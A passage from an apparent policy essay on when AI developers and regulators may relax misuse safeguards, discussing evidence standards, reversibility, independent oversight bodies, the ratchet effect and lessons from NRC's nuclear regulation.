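The remaining reason is that people overestimated the risk. This requires evidence about the danger itself, which might come from trials showing that novices with a model's help do no better at dangerous laboratory work than novices with an internet connection. A lack of proof that the model is dangerous would not be enough. The trial results would apply only to the models tested and others no more capable, so the developer would need fresh evidence before leaving the safeguard out of a stronger model.

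Some developers will argue that a safeguard is pointless because attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model. This can be true, but the competitor can make the same argument about the first developer's model. A regulator should accept the argument only if the other model can no longer be withdrawn, for instance because anyone can download its weights, and is about as useful to an attacker in practice.

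The evidence for lowering a requirement should be stronger where a mistake would be harder to undo. A developer that hosts its own model can switch a filter back on within hours. It can also run the filter without blocking anything and record what the filter would have stopped, though only for requests whose answers could do little harm. The developer can do neither once it has released the model's weights.

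### Who should decide

The people who want to release a product shouldn't decide alone which safeguards it can do without. For minor safeguards, a safety officer who doesn't report to the product team could decide and record the reasons. For safeguards against mass harm, an outside body should approve the change in advance. California lets a company publish its reasons up to 30 days after changing its framework, which is too late for an outside body to review them before the change.

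An independent body may also reduce the ratchet effect. Levine, Rickman and Trillas (2011) show in a model of public procurement that a government can overcome the effect by delegating to an independent regulator whose preferences differ from its own. For example, a regulator who gives more weight to companies' costs than ministers do may be less tempted to demand 99 as soon as a developer achieves it. But the same preference could make the regulator too willing to approve weaker safeguards, so a different body might have to review removals.

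Outside experts can't examine every change. In November 2026, the NRC narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, such as first-of-a-kind designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). AI regulators could reasonably limit an expert panel in a similar way. But the panel should be able to choose other cases itself, because a regulator or company in a hurry might classify an important change as routine.

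### Should a requirement be able to fall at all?

People are less willing to raise a duty if it can never be lowered again. Suppose a regulator is considering a safeguard that would cost €10 million a year. It has an even chance of working, in which case it would prevent €14 million of harm a year, and she will know after one year whether it works. Over ten years, the expected benefit is €70 million. If she can cancel the safeguard after the first year if it doesn't work, the expected cost is €55 million, so it is worth trying. If she can never cancel it, the cost is €100 million, and a careful regulator would refuse. Companies face the same calculation when they decide what to promise in a safety framework.

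The opposing argument is that under intense competition, companies and governments will use any available means to lower requirements, whether or not the evidence supports it. Anthropic dropped its pause partly because competitors would not stop, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they had applied to anyone. In its radiation proposal, NRC lists global competition in artificial intelligence among the reasons for urgent action, because AI needs so much electricity. NRC made the proposal after an order from the president, although the science had changed little since the agency defended ALARA in 2021.

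Yet the same case shows that a requirement for evidence can limit how far a regulator lowers its requirements. The order told NRC to consider fixed limits below which radiation would count as harmless, but NRC declined to adopt them because the evidence didn't support such a threshold for cancer. It also kept the linear model and the basic dose limits. The requirement that relied on the word "reasonably" was the vaguest part of the system and the easiest to weaken.

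An AI law could allow requirements to fall only for reasons listed in advance, and exclude a competitor's release date from those reasons. A developer that wanted to drop a working safeguard to keep up with competitors would then have to ask lawmakers to change the rule for everyone. That process would be slow and public, and competitors would get the same relief, so the developer would gain little advantage from asking.
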